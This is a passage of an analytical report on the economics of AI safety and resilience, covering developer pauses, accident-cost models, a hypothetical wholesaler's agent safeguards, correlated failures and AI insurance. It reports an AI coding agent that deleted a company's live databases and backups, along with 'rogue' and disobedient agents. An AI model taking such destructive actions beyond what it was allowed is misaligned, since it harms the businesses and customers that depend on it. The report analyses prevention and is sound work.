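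The broadest pauses all came after an incident. This doesn't count entirely against the companies, since a firm that discovers a larger danger than it expected ought to change its plans, and doing so is better than the complacency that Dillon and Tinsley found after near misses. OpenAI also did more the second time, when it attacked its own defences before restarting. But its first response was too narrow, and it began its largest run without knowing about weaknesses that its own agents could find within days.

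The limits on Astra, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's protection against theft all came before any known harm of the kind they were meant to prevent. In each case, the company also had a commercial reason to be careful. A wave of cyberattacks through Astra would have brought lawsuits and new regulation, customers don't want a disobedient agent, and no company wants its main asset stolen. People who might have been harmed benefit whatever the motive, but these decisions can't show what a developer would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

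A harder case would be one where customers like a model and it behaves well in everyday use, but tests suggest a small chance that it will cause a disaster years later. A rival would be about to release a similar model, most of the losses would fall on people other than the developer, and no incident would have alarmed the public. None of the decisions in the table fits that description, although GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest.

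On the day of Anthropic's listing, its CEO, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not give in to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, this goes further than the February policy because it doesn't depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. However, it includes no measure of confidence that outsiders could check. Investors bought the shares anyway, so they may expect the delays to be short, or they may not believe the pledge. The pledge would be much more convincing if Anthropic held back a profitable model while a competitor was selling a better one, and published the test results that led it to wait.

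## What resilience costs and whether it pays

More spending on resilience makes sense only if the losses it avoids exceed the cost of the safeguards and of any delay they cause. The evidence on this is better for everyday accidents than for disasters.

### Benefits after the cost of accidents

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that firms and countries should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon. Whoever develops it first gets a head start, but a slower competitor with fewer accidents could still overtake them.

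Jackson describes four hypothetical futures in which AI brings large benefits but accident costs differ. In the first, small incidents mostly hurt whoever caused them. In the second, accident costs offset most of the benefits. In the third, damage often spreads between firms, and costs slightly exceed benefits. In the fourth, costs are nearly catastrophic.

For the two middle futures, he draws a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower accident costs. His graphs have no dollar amounts, so the table uses invented ones. It assumes that each firm gains $100 million a year from AI before accidents, and that the runner-up starts three years late.

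| Future | Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly result | Careful firm's yearly result | When the careful firm overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | $20 million | +$80 million | +$81 million | After 243 years |
| Small net benefit | $95 million | +$5 million | +$9.75 million | After about 6 years |
| Small net cost | $102 million | −$2 million | +$3.1 million | It is ahead before it starts |
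| Large net cost | $200 million | −$100 million | −$90 million | It is ahead, but would do better not to start |

A small advantage in safety matters a great deal when accidents use up nearly all the benefits, but hardly at all otherwise. Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest, which is closest to the first future. In that future, even a firm with no accidents would need 15 years to make up a three-year delay.

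The second future is also less favourable than it looks. The table leaves out the cost of the safeguards, and the careful firm's advantage disappears if they cost more than $4.75 million a year. With a 20% discount rate, the careful firm takes 11 years to overtake the leader instead of six, and the leader could copy the safeguards in the meantime. However, a late starter can learn from the leader's accidents and may avoid much of the development cost.

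Jackson's argument is more convincing as a case for hedging. Nobody knows which future is coming, and a firm can often add safeguards without starting three years late. If the safeguards cost little, the firm loses little in the first future and may survive the third because of them.

### Can careful organisations prevent accidents?

Jackson expects damaging accidents even where firms take precautions. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow was concerned with systems whose parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee, and where each step follows the last so quickly that people have little time to intervene. In such systems, he wrote, "there is a form of accident that is inevitable", because small failures will sometimes combine faster than operators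 can understand them. Extra safety devices help with known failures but also add parts that can interact.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve this. Unexpected problems require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while fast, tightly linked processes require strict central rules, and he thought an organisation could not have both.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, crowded deck with few serious accidents. The navy's ranks apply in quiet periods, but when the deck is busy, people defer to whoever knows the job best. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations if they see a danger. Crews also train constantly and check each other's work.

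Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, yet he found a series of near misses. One night in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons.

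Perrow claims that some accidents will happen whatever people do, but careful organisations could still have far fewer of them, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. For a firm with AI agents, both views support spending on recovery as well as prevention. The firm can also change the conditions Perrow worried about. If the wholesaler holds every unusually large payment for a day, its staff have time to notice a mistake. The carrier's methods would be harder to copy, because a crew practises the same work for months, while the model behind an agent may change several times a year.

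### Measured returns on prevention

The best evidence that outside checks can reduce accidents cheaply comes from ordinary workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it hadn't picked. Inspectors usually go where injuries are high, so without random selection, inspected firms would look dangerous.

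Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to the firms' employment, sales, credit ratings or survival.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9%. At Cohn and Wardlaw's rough estimate of $99,000 per injury, preventing those injuries would be worth about $240,000 to the employer. The regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

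Employers could presumably have made many of these improvements without an inspection. Perhaps managers had overlooked changes that would pay for themselves, or perhaps the changes cost money, but too little to detect in a comparison of about 800 workplaces. The studies measure the effect of an inspection, not the return on each dollar a firm spends on safety.

The result probably applies to simple faults in how firms set up AI agents, such as unnecessary permissions or untested backups. It applies less well to disasters. Injuries are common enough to count, and workplace inspectors know what a safe machine looks like, whereas nobody has an equally settled standard for a safe agent.

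For disasters, government spending on floods, storms and earthquakes is a useful comparison. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness in the United States prevents about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters reward a governing party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. The National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering models in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) and found that federal grants return $6 per dollar. The two estimates cover different kinds of spending, but both put the benefit well above the cost.

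A firm could still sensibly turn down such an investment. Suppose that $1 of protection brings equal savings each year for 75 years, and that these are worth $6 at a 2% discount rate. At 7% the same savings are worth $2.20, and at 20% they are worth 78 cents, less than the protection cost. An AI agent may be obsolete in three years, so its safeguards have to repay their cost much faster than a flood wall does, but many of them also cost far less.

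Software gives a closer comparison. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used data systems. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a small error but handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have revealed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. The study had the benefit of hindsight and did not compare the cost of testing with the losses, but its finding is a good reason to test recovery before it is needed.

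### What safeguards would cost the wholesaler

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent's access token gave it more permissions than it needed. The backups were also deleted, and the latest surviving copy was three months old. A person watching the agent could hardly have reacted in time, but narrower permissions or a backup the agent couldn't reach would have prevented most of the damage.

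Jackson recommends that firms limit what agents can reach and how fast they can act, monitor their behaviour, and plan for working without them. The table lists illustrative costs of five safeguards for the wholesaler, assuming clerks cost $40 an hour.

| Safeguard | Cost | Main benefit | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access: the agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $1 million a day | $6,000 a year for clerks to handle 3,000 exceptions, plus setup | A $10 million failure becomes a $1 million one if someone notices within a day | Small repeated errors |
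| Staged release: the agent handles one invoice in ten for three months | $45,000 in delayed savings | Common faults appear while they are cheap | Rare failures |
| Rollback: daily copies of supplier records that the agent can't change | $5,000 a year | Staff can restore deleted or altered records | Money that has left the account |
| Human review of the riskiest 18.8% of payments | $37,600 a year | Clerks can stop a bad payment before it goes out | Errors in payments that look safe |
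| Staff practice: clerks process 2% of invoices without the agent | $12,000 a year | Some people can still do the work and spot fraud | A long outage, which would need about eight full-time clerks |

The 18.8% comes from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 records of real coding agents at work to estimate how much money each action put at risk. Intervening only where the expected saving exceeded the cost of review kept the worst losses as low as a panel of AI reviewers did, while reviewing 18.8% of tasks instead of 51.3%. That difference would be worth $65,000 a year to the wholesaler. But the losses were based on scenarios, not insurance claims, and the share of invoices that need review may be different.

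The benefits of these safeguards overlap, so the wholesaler can't add them up. The payment limit cuts the expected loss from a rare failure from $100,000 a year to $10,000. After that, $37,600 of human review costs more than the remaining expected loss. Review could still pay for itself by catching everyday errors. If the agent charged twice on one invoice in a hundred, at a cost of about $1 million a year, the clerks would need to catch only about 4% of those errors to cover the cost of review.

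Staged release also protects mainly against common faults. If the agent made the same double charges, errors during the three-month trial would cost about $26,000, compared with $258,000 if it had handled every invoice. But a failure with a 1% chance of occurring each year has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing during the trial.

Staged release protects against some faults better than rollback does. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers, it could have stopped after crashing about 85,000. But the other 99% would have waited longer for protection against new attacks.

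### Many agents with the same flaw

The wholesaler can limit its own agent, but it can do little about a flaw in a model that thousands of other firms also use. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain why having more agents does not spread out this risk. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

The expected harm from one agent is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how far it can spread. With many agents, the total harm also depends on whether they fail together. Suppose an insurer covers firms that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, and charges each one $150,000.

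| Firms insured | Premiums collected | Usual yearly losses if failures are independent | Losses in one year in a hundred if all share the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15 million | $0 to $30 million | $1 billion |
| 10,000 | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion | $100 billion |

The average loss is the same whether failures are independent or come from one flaw that affects every customer. If they are independent, the yearly total becomes more predictable as the pool grows, so the insurer with 10,000 customers can almost always pay. Adding customers who all share the flaw only increases the insurer's total loss when it causes a failure.

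Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains. Let q be the yearly chance of a shared failure, S the average loss per customer when it happens, and O the average loss otherwise. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q)(S − O)²

With q = 1%, S = $10 million and O = 0, the standard deviation is about $1 million per customer, however many customers there are. With 10,000 independent failure risks, it would be about $10,000.

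Nagaraj and Lee find that putting agents on separate networks helps stop a failure from spreading from one agent to another, but does nothing about a flaw they all share. Using different models helps with shared flaws, but agents can still fail together if they react to each other. For example, several banks' agents might each hold back payments because they see the others doing so.

The paper's strongest claim is that only prevention works against irreversible harm. This assumes that reviewers can't stop a harmful action before it happens. But a clerk who must approve a payment can stop it, so the result is better read as an argument for checks before an action rather than monitoring afterwards. The paper's numbers are also illustrative, so the model can't show how large the danger is.

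Using several models also has a drawback. If the second-best model fails twice as often as the best, moving half the firms to it raises the total number of failures by 50% but halves the largest simultaneous loss. A central bank might accept that trade-off. An individual firm that switched would get a worse agent, while most of the benefit would go to others, so firms will probably use too few different models unless someone gives them an incentive to diversify.

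### How insurance could price a failure

Insurance can make a manager take notice of a rare loss, because the premium is a cost in this year's accounts. Xu and colleagues propose a premium of

P = (1 + θ)E + λC

where E is the expected loss, θ is the insurer's margin, C is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the charge for bearing those cases.

For the wholesaler over a year, E is $100,000. C is $2 million, the average loss over the worst five years in a hundred, when one year has a loss of $10 million and the other four have none. With a margin of 20% and λ = 0.3, one of the values the researchers tested, the premium is $720,000. That is more than the wholesaler used to pay its clerks, so it would do better not to automate at that price. If it caps the loss by limiting the agent to $1 million a day, the premium falls to $72,000, which the $200,000 saved by letting the agent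 act alone more than covers.

This works only if the insurer looks at how each customer uses its agent. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a single price for each AI product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. Those customers would leave, and the price would rise for everyone who stayed. More accurate prices corrected the overpayment but did not reduce the largest losses. On the real coding records, adding controls reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

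Insurance can also make firms less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and risk-based prices outweigh this carelessness. It argues that insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to punish a firm for those risks in advance and managers tend to underestimate them. For frontier developers, it recommends compulsory catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Its author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

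Some insurers already check their customers. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, which specialises in AI, tests a client's models and risk management before offering cover. Armilla declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. But insurers can underprice risks to win customers, or accept paperwork instead of real precautions.

### What insurers leave out

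Many insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, standard wording has allowed US insurers to write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

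Cyber insurance is more likely to cover the victim of an AI agent's attack than the firm running the agent. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, finds that AI exclusions are not yet common in cyber policies, so a company attacked by another firm's agent may well have cover. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, but a firm's own agent may cause a loss using access that the firm gave it. Even when a policy covers AI, the limit can be low. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million of cover that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

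If the wholesaler's agent misdirected $10 million using its own valid password, both policies could therefore fail to pay. An exclusion does give a firm more reason to prevent losses, because the firm must bear them itself, but only if it knows about the exclusion and has enough money for the loss to matter.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies on insurers' public statements, so it does not show which claims insurers would pay. It describes the failure of a widely shared model as the clearest new problem for insurers, because many customers could claim at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has similarly said that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

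Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a precedent. Congress passed it because no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident. The Act required large reactors to carry as much private insurance as was available (at the time, $60 million), provided up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability at the combined amount. The cap let the industry grow but left the public with the risk of larger losses. A similar scheme for AI would need strict conditions, or developers would have less reason to avoid the worst accidents.

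### Matching the remedy to the cause

Liability, audits and fines can also make firms spend more on resilience. Each addresses a different reason for spending too little.

| Measure | Reason for underspending that it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for damage | Other people bear the loss | Victims may be unable to prove fault, and a small firm may be unable to pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The firm couldn't pay for the loss, or its managers misjudge the chance | Insurers may misprice a new risk or refuse to cover it |
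| Independent audits, which Illinois has put into law | Managers misjudge the risk, and customers can't see it | Auditors may miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for |
| EU fines | Skipping safeguards is profitable until an accident happens | A large firm may treat the fine as a business cost |
| The voluntary White House Accord | Each firm fears falling behind if it alone submits to checks | Nobody can enforce it, and it does not limit speed |

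The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. By the high estimate in the previous section, a month's delay could cost Anthropic $3 billion. Even the certainty of the largest possible fine might therefore not persuade a developer to wait a month. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market could matter more, just as losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did.

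The Accord could still be useful if it leads companies to find problems they would otherwise miss, as the workplace inspections did. But the inspectors in those studies could impose penalties, and they came whether or not the employer wanted them. Gan's model also suggests that safety audits alone would not slow the race between developers.

### When resilience spending goes wrong

A safeguard can do harm by delaying something useful. In the driverless-car models described earlier, waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many avoidable deaths, and the same could be true of delaying an AI system that helps doctors find cancer. This objection applies mainly to safeguards that delay a release. It is much weaker against narrower permissions or separate backups, which a firm can often add in days.

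Companies can also comply with a rule without becoming safer. Boeing and the US aviation regulator followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing how a firm performs instead of reading its procedures. They could restore a backup, turn off the agent for a day, or send the clerks fake invoices. Firms may then prepare for those particular tests, so auditors would have to vary them and give little warning.

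Fixed costs favour large companies. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would earn enough to cover a $1 million audit in about eight minutes, but the same audit would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $10 million. Exempting small firms would protect competition, but a small firm's agent can still do great damage if it controls other people's money. A better rule would consider how much harm the agent's authority lets it do, as well as the size of the company. A company with ten employees would need a full audit if its agent could empty customers' bank accounts, and a company of any size would need little checking for an agent that can only draft emails.
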